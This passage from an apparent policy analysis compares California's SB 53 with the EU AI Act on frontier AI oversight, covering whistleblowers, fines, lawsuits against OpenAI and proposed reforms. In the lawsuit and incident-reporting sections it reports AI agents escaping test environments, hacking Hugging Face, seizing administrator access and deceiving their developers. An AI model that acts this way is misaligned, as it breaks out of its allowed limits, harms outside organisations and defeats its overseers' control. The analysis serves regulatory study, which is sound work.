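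"Illusion" is too strong, because SB 53 leaves in place section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, under which other employees can report violations of SB 53. But the engineer lacks SB 53's protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. This matters because much dangerous conduct in AI development is legal. For example, the tester could report a danger from model B even though the model is below the compute threshold, while the engineer would have to find a law that Larch had broken.

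A covered employee can safely report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list doesn't include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though the Office receives the incident reports. The general law may protect employees who report violations to the Office, since it covers reports to government agencies, but an employee who thinks Larch has hidden an incident would be safer going to the Attorney General.

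SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the whistleblowers it covers. An employee who sues only has to show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A court can order temporary relief, which stays in force during any appeal, and can make the developer pay a successful employee's legal fees.

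Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised yearly report on covered employees' disclosures. This may give the first public indication of whether anyone uses these protections.

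### Whistleblowers in the EU

The EU relies on its general whistleblower law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* shows that the directive also applies to breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, whether or not they have safety jobs, so Larch's engineer and the outside specialist could both qualify. However, it protects people who report breaches of the law and, unlike California's law, has no separate ground for reporting a catastrophic danger.

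The AI Office has set up an encrypted reporting channel. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes it as open to people professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the person within 14 whether it can handle the case. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it tells them what it has done.

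The whistleblower channel opened before 2 August 2026, when the directive began to cover reports about the AI Act automatically. Anyone who used the channel before that date had to rely mainly on confidentiality. Karl Koch, the founder of an AI whistleblower initiative, argues in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* that existing rules on reporting unsafe products may already have covered some cases.

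A more lasting problem is that the AI Office has limited power to protect people who report from abroad. Koch points out that US regulators accept foreign tips despite a similar limit. A tester in San Francisco could use the EU channel, but EU law might not help much if Larch dismissed the tester for doing so. SB 53 might not help either, because it lists federal authorities, but no foreign ones, among the recipients of protected reports.

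### Orders to change or withdraw a model

When the Commission finds a problem, it can do more than fine the company. The Commission's *Article 93* lets it request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives for foreign providers
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
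- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

These are more than polite requests, because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties specific to systemic-risk models. Suppose Larch protects model A's weights badly, which would breach Article 55. The Commission couldn't use the first power to order Larch to comply. It could use the second power only if an evaluation had raised serious concern about a systemic risk. It could also use the third, but that is drastic. Separately, it could fine Larch for the breach. So the omission mostly removes the mildest order, which a regulator would normally want to try first. The AI Office could probably get the same result through a dialogue with Larch, since Larch would know it could be fined.

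A company under investigation can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This may be the Act's best way to improve a company's general conduct. An order to withdraw A affects only A, but Larch could offer to have outside experts test every new model, and the Commission could then make that offer binding.

A withdrawal order also has little effect on a model that was never on the market. If the Commission ordered Larch to withdraw C, Larch's staff could keep using it.

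SB 53 gives California no power to stop a release. If Larch released a model that its own tests showed could cause a catastrophe, the Attorney General could sue for a penalty, provided Larch had broken its framework. To get the model off the market, he would have to ask a court for an injunction under another law.

### Fines and civil penalties

Under the Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to find that the provider, intentionally or negligently, did one of four things:

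- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request for information, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation

Before fining a company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's response. When setting the fine, the Commission must take account of commitments made in a code of practice, so signing the Code may lower a company's fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

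Section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code also lists four grounds for a penalty. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a compliant version of a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation.

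### Smaller developers have duties without a penalty

SB 53 places several duties on all frontier developers, but its penalty section applies only to large ones. Sorrel, a smaller developer with revenue of $300 million, must publish a transparency report for model D, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. If D escaped Sorrel's control and killed someone, and Sorrel told nobody, Sorrel would be breaking the law, but the chapter contains no penalty for that violation.

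The Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and might have reasoned that most of them would follow a clear legal duty without the threat of a penalty. That is plausible for the transparency report, which Sorrel can write in a paragraph. It is less plausible for reporting incidents, because a company has the most to gain from staying silent when something has gone badly wrong.

The Attorney General might also be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices and so lets a plaintiff build a case on a breach of another statute. SB 53 expressly preserves remedies under existing law. Sorrel would object that the Legislature decided whom to penalise and that a court shouldn't override that decision by applying a different law. The objection seems stronger against a fine than against an injunction requiring Sorrel to file the missing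 report.

Sorrel could still face some consequences under SB 53. The whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code, outside the chapter with the penalty section, and a covered employee can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation. It would be odd, though, if Sorrel could be liable for retaliating against an employee who revealed an incident but not for hiding the incident.

### What a breach could cost

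The two maximums are very far apart for a large company.

| Developer | Annual turnover | Maximum EU fine | Maximum SB 53 penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company with a frontier model | $20 billion | $600 million | $1 million |
| Larch | $900 million | $27 million | $1 million |
| Sorrel | $300 million | €15 million, because 3% would be only $9 million | None |

The company in the first row takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty per violation, about every 26 minutes. California would have to prove 600 violations, and win the maximum for each, to match the largest fine the company could face in the EU. The gap narrows for smaller companies, but the pattern reverses once turnover is low enough that the EU's maximum fine is fixed at €15 million. Sorrel therefore risks a larger share of its turnover in the EU than the largest companies do, while it faces no penalty under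 California's penalty section.

SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations. Suppose Larch promises in its framework to test A every month, then skips six months. The Attorney General could count six violations, with penalties of up to $6 million, while Larch would argue that it made one decision to stop testing and so committed one violation. A developer that never publishes a transparency report may also have committed only one violation, however long the report is missing, because the penalty section sets no daily penalty.

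Fines this size can be cheaper than complying. Suppose Larch has promised to let an outside laboratory test C for three months before release, and C would earn $10 million a month. Skipping the test gains Larch $30 million. If California treated this as one violation, Larch would keep at least $29 million of that after paying the fine. The largest possible EU fine, $27 million, would still leave it $3 million ahead. The power to withdraw C is a more serious threat, because every month off the market would cost Larch another $10 million. Lost customers and lawsuits from anyone C harmed could also matter much more than either fine.

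A reasonable argument for keeping California's penalties low is that large developers write the promises the state enforces against them, so higher penalties would give them a stronger reason to promise less. If the maximum were $600 million, Larch's lawyers would probably delete the three-month test from the framework. The EU has less of this problem because the Act and the Code set many of the requirements. Higher penalties in California would therefore work best for duties that the Legislature has defined itself, such as reporting an incident or publishing a document on time.

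### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's main enforcement action over frontier AI so far does not rely on SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public-nuisance law.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave deceptively, but removed safeguards for testing and used a test environment with flaws the models could exploit. OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In another incident, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. According to the complaint, the company has admitted to the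 Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

The nuisance claim is that this endangers the public at large, and that anyone with an internet-connected computer has to bear some of the cost of protecting themselves from OpenAI's experiments. The deception allegations concern OpenAI's public assurances that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely.

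Two of the complaint's allegations look a lot like violations of SB 53: that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. SB 53 penalises large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks, and it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

There are several plausible reasons to use the older laws anyway. SB 53 doesn't require a company to follow its internal policies, which may go beyond its published framework. A statement about containing hacking agents may not count as one about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. Bonta is also asking for an injunction and abatement (an order to remove the nuisance) as well as civil penalties, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. Even if each of 80 losses of control broke a promise in OpenAI's framework,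 and a court counted them separately, the maximum penalty would be $80 million.

The state could still use SB 53 in the case by arguing that breaching it was an unlawful business practice. But the suit already shows that the older laws can apply to conduct that SB 53's reporting rules didn't cover. The disadvantage of the older laws is that they don't set out in advance what a safe test looks like. A court would have to decide that after the attack, and other developers would have to infer from the judgment what they should have been doing.

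According to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI companies have found. He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) also quotes him calling OpenAI's effort to understand the problem "extensive and transparent".

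Pusateri is right that other companies have had similar incidents, as Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures show. That could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. His account of OpenAI's cooperation also contradicts the complaint's account of the subpoenas, and a court can check both accounts against what the company handed over.

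### A lawsuit by private groups

Four days before the state sued, four nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites incidents beyond Hugging Face, including an agent that got into an Australian government healthcare database and another that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

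The groups could not have sued under SB 53's penalty section, because only the Attorney General can use it. The Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs ask for an injunction, but they generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. That may be the hardest part of the case for groups whose main complaint is danger to the public. If they can show such a loss, a court could consider limits on five companies at once, which neither SB 53 nor the state's suit would produce.

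### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began using its powers in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests to leading developers covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She didn't name the companies that received them.

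By mid-October the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already volunteered documents and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered, among other things, whether the models run in environments they can't break out of. In a speech on 14 October, she said the requests also covered external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

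These questions are largely about how a company runs its tests. Through them, the Commission can examine firm-level conduct even though most of the Act's duties attach to individual models. It asks about the company's practices to find out whether the company has met its duties for a model.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A formal investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

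Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted to know whether the attacks had hit any organisations based in the EU. The answer could affect whether the Commission can order mitigation, because that power depends on a systemic risk "at Union level". An attack on a European company would be the simplest evidence of such a risk, though the Commission could also argue that a model able to break into Hugging Face could break into a European company too.

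The main legal obstacle is the Act's exclusion for research and testing, since both companies' incidents happened during tests. The sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument would be easier to make about a model already on the EU market than about one the company never released.

Timing is another difficulty, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI would probably argue that the Commission can't fine it for anything that happened before 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that weak containment or poor risk assessment continued after that date. It could also fine OpenAI for any misleading answers to its requests, and the July date would be no defence because the Commission sent the first request on 24 August.

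## Choosing how to close the gaps

California is more likely than the EU to rewrite its rules soon. The EU finished amending its AI Act in July 2026 without changing the duties on general-purpose models, though the Commission can still change the compute threshold or issue guidance without new legislation. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations for a much stricter California law, and legislators have begun drafting bills. They could close the gaps in several ways, but a change that brings Larch's model B under the law may do almost nothing about model C.

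### Triggers based on spending

SB 53 covers a company once it sets out to train a large enough model. A legislature could instead base coverage on how much the company spends. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models would count. Legislators could choose a different figure, or count only spending on computing power.

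Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that a developer can create serious risks that don't come from any one model's properties. It might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such theft. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other is weaker but can provide instructions for making a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where an internal failure can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous. By contrast, a drugmaker's conduct doesn't usually make a drug riskier once it has left the factory.

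A spending test also avoids some disputes over compute. A company that spends $5 billion a year is covered whether or not synthetic data counts towards its training compute. The test would raise accounting disputes, since a developer that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers would have to divide the cost between the two. But Ball and Ramakrishnan expect legislators to update a spending threshold less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

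Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hybrid law in which training one large model triggers duties that cover the whole company, and they think it could be a sensible intermediate step. SB 53's framework duty works roughly like this, except that the framework only has to cover frontier models. California would have to change both the definition of a developer and which models the framework must cover, because if it changed only the definition, Larch could still leave model B out of its framework.

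Which companies a spending test covers depends heavily on its threshold. At the prices assumed earlier, training A, B and C would cost Larch about $500 million in total. Even if Larch trained all three in one year, it would have to spend as much again on staff, experiments and other research to pass $1 billion. Sorrel spent a little over $200 million on model D and would probably be well below the threshold. If the spending test replaced the compute test, Sorrel would lose the duties it has now, including incident reporting. California could avoid this by covering any company that meets either test. A spending test would also treat a start-up that has raised billions but earns little as a large developer, which the current revenue test does not.

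A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this, for instance by treating companies under common control as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. SB 53 already adds up affiliates' revenue and could do the same with their spending.

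The harder problem is a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer to this. Strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Their concession is a good reason not to rely on a spending test alone, but such a test would still help with the largest companies.

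Much of the case for this approach comes from one author, Ball, who also argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for regulating firms, partly because developers adjust their models almost every week. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53. In that report, Ziosi and colleagues write that deciding which companies to cover is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

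### Capability tests, designation and a lower compute threshold

California could also bring B under the law by changing the definition of a frontier model. The option that sounds simplest is to list dangerous abilities in the definition, so that the law covers any model that gives, say, expert-level help with a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would discourage developers from looking for such abilities. If a bad test result brought B under the law, Larch could avoid the law by not testing B. They also point out that dangerous abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts disagree about which ones matter.

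These are good reasons not to use a capability test to decide who is covered. Such a test would work better as a second step. Once a company was covered because of its spending or computing, the law could require it to test its models and impose stricter duties on those that did badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that a trigger for clearly dangerous capabilities might be reasonable, if lawmakers write it cautiously.

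A power to designate models, like the one the European Commission has, depends less on the developer's honesty. A California official could designate B because it matches A on public benchmarks, whatever tests Larch had run. The official would first have to notice the model, so this would help with B but not with C, which nobody outside Larch can use. The state would also need staff who can judge models, and companies would be less certain whether the law covered them.

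The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) favours giving agencies more power of this kind. It criticises SB 53 because the state agency that reviews the law can only report to the Legislature, even though the law's text acknowledges that it may become outdated. ARI would have a federal law let agencies set formal safety standards and enforce them.

A federal agency with such powers could face challenges in court. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) discusses two changes in US law. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major importance. A law that listed criteria for designation, as the EU's does, would be easier to defend than one that required an agency to regulate "dangerous" models.

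Written criteria also protect developers. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration is regularly blocking releases of frontier models using criteria it hasn't specified. If so, developers already face a restriction harsher than designation and can't predict which models it will affect.

A lower compute threshold would be the easiest change to write. At 10^25 operations, the figure Anthropic favours for large developers, SB 53 would cover B, which took 4 × 10^25. But as training methods improve, equally capable models would in time fall below the new threshold too. Smaller runs are also harder to detect from outside. Caputo notes that regulators could follow the growth of pretraining by tracking the huge quantities of chips and energy it needed, but the 20,000 chips in the earlier example would finish a run of 10^25 operations in about two weeks.

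The best of these options would probably be to combine a lower threshold for large developers with a power to designate what the threshold misses. The revenue test would spare small companies most of the cost. However, a lower threshold would make California's rules inconsistent with New York's.

### Regular reports in place of reports at release

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a model when they release the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals instead. Each report would state whether the company had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, the company would also have to disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or to add substantially to the risk of severe harm.

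Under this system, nobody has to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Larch updated A every month, and each update added three points to A's score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. These updates led to an argument over what counts as a substantial modification. Quarterly reports would give the score as 46% at the end of March, 55% in June, 64% in September and 73% in December.

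Arnold and Llerena also favour regular reports, because the most capable models are often unavailable to the public. They cite METR's argument that such reports save time and give companies less reason to rush their assessments before a launch. But they insist on minimum requirements for the assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company isn't put at a disadvantage for searching hardest and finding problems.

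California could build on its existing quarterly summaries on internal use. The Legislature would need to require an assessment, set its minimum contents and stop letting developers choose a longer interval. A developer that releases many models a year might have less work overall if it no longer had to write a full report on each, while one that releases none would have more.

Replacing release reports entirely would be a mistake, though. If Larch released a new model on 2 April, just after a quarterly report, customers might use it for almost three months before reading anything about its risks. The duty to disclose major decisions could fill that gap only if Larch agreed that the release was major. A short risk summary on release day would take little work and prevent disputes about which releases are major.

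The information also has to reach someone who can use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether the reports would go to the public or the government. Arnold and Llerena want state agencies to be able to pass reports on unreleased models to federal officials, who have more expertise in national security. They say this information is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois", so other states that regulate AI have not solved the problem. They also note that the EU AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with non-EU countries under confidentiality agreements. US officials could therefore, in principle, learn about an American model from the EU before they learn about it from California.

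### Two repairs applied to models B and C

Larch has released B, which took 4 × 10^25 operations, and keeps C, which took 2 × 10^26, for its own staff. Suppose California considers two amendments:

- **A spending trigger.** Larch spends $1.1 billion a year on research, so the law covers it, and its framework and risk reports must include all its general-purpose models.
- **Regular reports.** Large frontier developers must assess every frontier model they use or sell, and report the results to the state every three months. The law's definitions stay the same.

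| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | No framework or report has to cover it | The framework covers it, but the state gets a summary only if Larch makes an assessment |
| With the spending trigger | The framework covers it, and Larch must publish a risk summary at release | Little changes while C stays inside the company |
| With regular reports | Nothing changes, because B is not a frontier model | Larch must assess it and report to the state every quarter |

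The spending trigger therefore mainly fixes the gap around B, and regular reports mainly fix the gap around C. With both amendments, and with reports covering all of Larch's general-purpose models, the state would also see how Larch uses B to check C's code.

The spending trigger would help with C in one situation. If Larch improved its methods and built C's successor with 8 × 10^25 operations, SB 53's current rules on internal use would not cover the new model, but a framework duty that included every general-purpose model would.

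Regular reports can come long after a model is first used. If Larch's staff started using C on 10 January, the first report might not be due until 31 March, 80 days later. A duty to report within two weeks of giving staff wide access would move the deadline to late January. Larch would probably argue about what "wide" means, so the law should define it with a number, such as 100 users or a certain amount of computing power.

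Neither amendment would do much about Sorrel. It spends too little for the first and has too little revenue for the second.

### Wider incident reporting

Arnold and Llerena would base incident reporting much more on what the government could learn from an event than on how much harm it caused. Developers would report events that were unexpected, that showed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that exposed a failure of safety or security. At a minimum, they would have to report model theft and loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. Deception alone would be enough to require a report, but an event would no longer have to involve deception to be reportable.

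In the earlier example, agents running on C broke into a supplier's systems, and SB 53's deadline depended on when Larch established that the agents had deceived it. Under this proposal, the break-in alone would require Larch to report. Arnold and Llerena would allow a simple notice first and a fuller account after the company had dealt with the emergency, which would keep the early reporting burden low.

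They also want the state to have a narrow power to adjust the rules. As officials learn which reports are useful, they could stop requiring reports on types of incident that are already well understood. Investigative powers would let officials ask for details that nobody could anticipate in a standard form, such as what instructions the agents had received and how quickly the company warned the victims. Arnold and Llerena note that a company that volunteers information currently gets more scrutiny than one that stays quiet.

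A wider definition risks producing too many reports, especially if it uses a vague phrase like "unexpected behaviour". Limiting the duty to frontier models and to the kinds of event described above should keep the number manageable. Even under a wider definition, developers couldn't report incidents they never notice, as Anthropic's unread test logs showed.

Arnold and Llerena report that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California's SB 53 does, so all three laws probably leave out the attack on Hugging Face. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, but that doesn't help much if the incident isn't reportable. New York's new oversight office can also write rules, which might help more.

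The EU could improve its incident reporting without amending the Act. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that companies may report too little partly because the definition of a serious incident is unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI recommends interpreting the reporting duty in light of its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. The Commission could do much of this through guidance, although a court might later interpret the duty more narrowly.

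### What OpenAI asked California to add

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

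OpenAI asked that developers also be required to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. It proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly meet this definition. Because the definition says "could", it also doesn't require actual injury or enormous damage, as SB 53 does. But it leaves out incidents that affect only the developer, such as OpenAI's agents gaining administrator-level access to the company's own systems. It also seems to leave out a model that escapes and does nothing else. The takeover of the German wiki is probably left out too, unless the agents could have reached confidential information there. Arnold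 and Llerena's proposal would cover more of these cases. OpenAI's proposal has the advantage of requiring developers to look for incidents, which a reporting duty alone does not.

Some observers suspect that OpenAI wants rules its competitors will struggle to meet. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who heads a company that makes AI control systems, argues that the extra cost could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI has written that its new safeguards required substantial engineering work and computing power and delayed its research. A year earlier, when it wanted fewer state rules, it told Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often can't.

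The suspicion is reasonable, but how much it counts against the proposal depends on who would have to comply. If only large frontier developers had the new duties, a start-up would be exempt until its revenue passed $500 million. Larch, with $900 million, would have to comply and would find it harder than OpenAI would. If the duties applied to every frontier developer, Sorrel would also have to pay for continuous monitoring, and Kimura's objection would be much stronger. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they help OpenAI.

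Others mostly noticed the change of position. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny", but welcomed that the company acknowledged a model can be dangerous before release. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

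### Mandatory independent audits

SB 53 lets a developer judge its own compliance, but under an audit requirement, someone else would check it. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have found out whether the company assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control. The Midas Project could only try to infer this from the published documents.

California has already set up part of the system. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), California is the third state to adopt such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia. But neither law requires a company to use an auditor, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom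 Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026).

Newsom's November recommendations would require companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would also set baseline standards for AI companies.

The standards matter at least as much as the audits. If Larch's framework commits it only to "an appropriate review" before release, an auditor checking compliance will nearly always find that Larch complied. ARI argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them.

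New York nearly adopted such a standard. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments before signing it in December 2025, and IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that these aligned the law closely with California's. ARI's statement suggests that the final law left out the standard.

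A second difficulty is finding enough good auditors. ARI argues that a private market for this work doesn't yet exist, so the government would have to provide the checks at first. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI. If the state required audits before there were enough qualified auditors, developers might wait months for an audit or hire someone unqualified. The early draft of SB 53 dealt with this by delaying audits until 2030, which now looks very late.

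Auditors also need access to valuable secrets, and a developer that pays for its own audit can choose a lenient auditor. AB 1405's independence standards should help with the second problem, and a state agency could go further by assigning auditors itself.

Ball proposes a voluntary alternative in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a higher standard of care. Certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies could compete on cost and methods, with safeguards to stop them from competing by lowering their standards. The weakness is that this protection is worth nothing for a model without customers, so Larch would benefit from it for A and B but not for C.

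Lawfare describes another option, which the federal executive branch is considering. A self-regulatory organisation would set binding rules for all frontier developers and enforce them under a government supervisor. Industry expertise would make the rules better informed, but critics worry that the companies would capture the organisation or that it would overregulate them. Lawfare argues that careful design can limit both risks.

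Support for outside checks has grown since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they will commit to third-party monitoring. Their willingness makes a mandatory rule easier to pass. It also makes the rule more useful, because a company can later drop a voluntary commitment.

### California after the 2026 session

The Legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53's main duties in 2026. OpenAI made its request ten days before the session ended on 31 August, and Newsom was still asking for changes on the same subjects on 18 September, when he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require outside evaluations, verify companies' frameworks and make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable.

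The recommendations that followed in November go beyond the repairs discussed above. They would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, which SB 53 does not allow. They would also let the state cap the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input. Ziosi and colleagues list such self-improvement among the challenges California will have to address, along with better evaluations and fuller incident reports.

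Newsom's announcement refers to standards for "all AI companies". If legislators took that literally, a five-person start-up would need the same independent testing as OpenAI, and the objection that the rules burden small companies would be very hard to answer. Legislators will probably need a size threshold, so they will again have to choose whether to base it on compute, spending or revenue.

On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue an executive order the following week. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Newsom did not name the lawmakers. Separately, Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. Newsom's order is meant to help agencies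 prepare for laws that have not yet passed, so developers won't have new duties until the Legislature acts.

Newsom wants a special session because a law passed in one could take effect immediately. But a new Legislature is due to be sworn in on 7 December, so the decision whether to call one will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra. Becerra called the recommendations a starting point and said he wants the law to include standards, independent verification, "full incident reporting" and shutdown authority. He therefore supports at least two of the repairs, wider incident reporting and independent checks, but the details are undecided.

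### Whether federal law could override the states

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding SB 53, but it still could. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that threatens to preempt state laws (displace them with federal law), including California's on frontier models, according to the Governor of California's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so Congress is the larger threat to SB 53. CSIS reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears the effect on development.

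Supporters of preemption want one set of rules. Thierer (2025) told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that the country needs a clear national framework to compete internationally and protect small-business innovation. The argument for preemption will become stronger if states start closing the gaps in different ways. If California lowered its compute threshold while New York kept 10^26 and Illinois adopted a spending test, a developer would have to work out its status under three different tests.

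The most detailed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that its rules on frontier models closely follow the state laws. LawAI explains that it would add regular audits by independent organisations, overseen by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would get $100 million a year. This requirement would go further than SB 53. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override the state laws it discusses, including AI measures in California and Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the bill's future uncertain, partly because preemption of state laws is so contentious.

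According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed in a June 2026 blueprint to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt state law. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". ARI would accept preemption only if it were narrow and conditional.

OpenAI's plan carries the risk that Congress might copy the state laws before the states have fixed them. If Congress adopted SB 53's current definitions, B would be exempt across the country, the Hugging Face attack would probably still not be reportable, and California could no longer fix either problem. A federal law could avoid this by letting states go further or by giving a federal agency the power to update the definitions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects a national law in the first part of 2027, when California's new governor and Legislature would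 be working on their own law.
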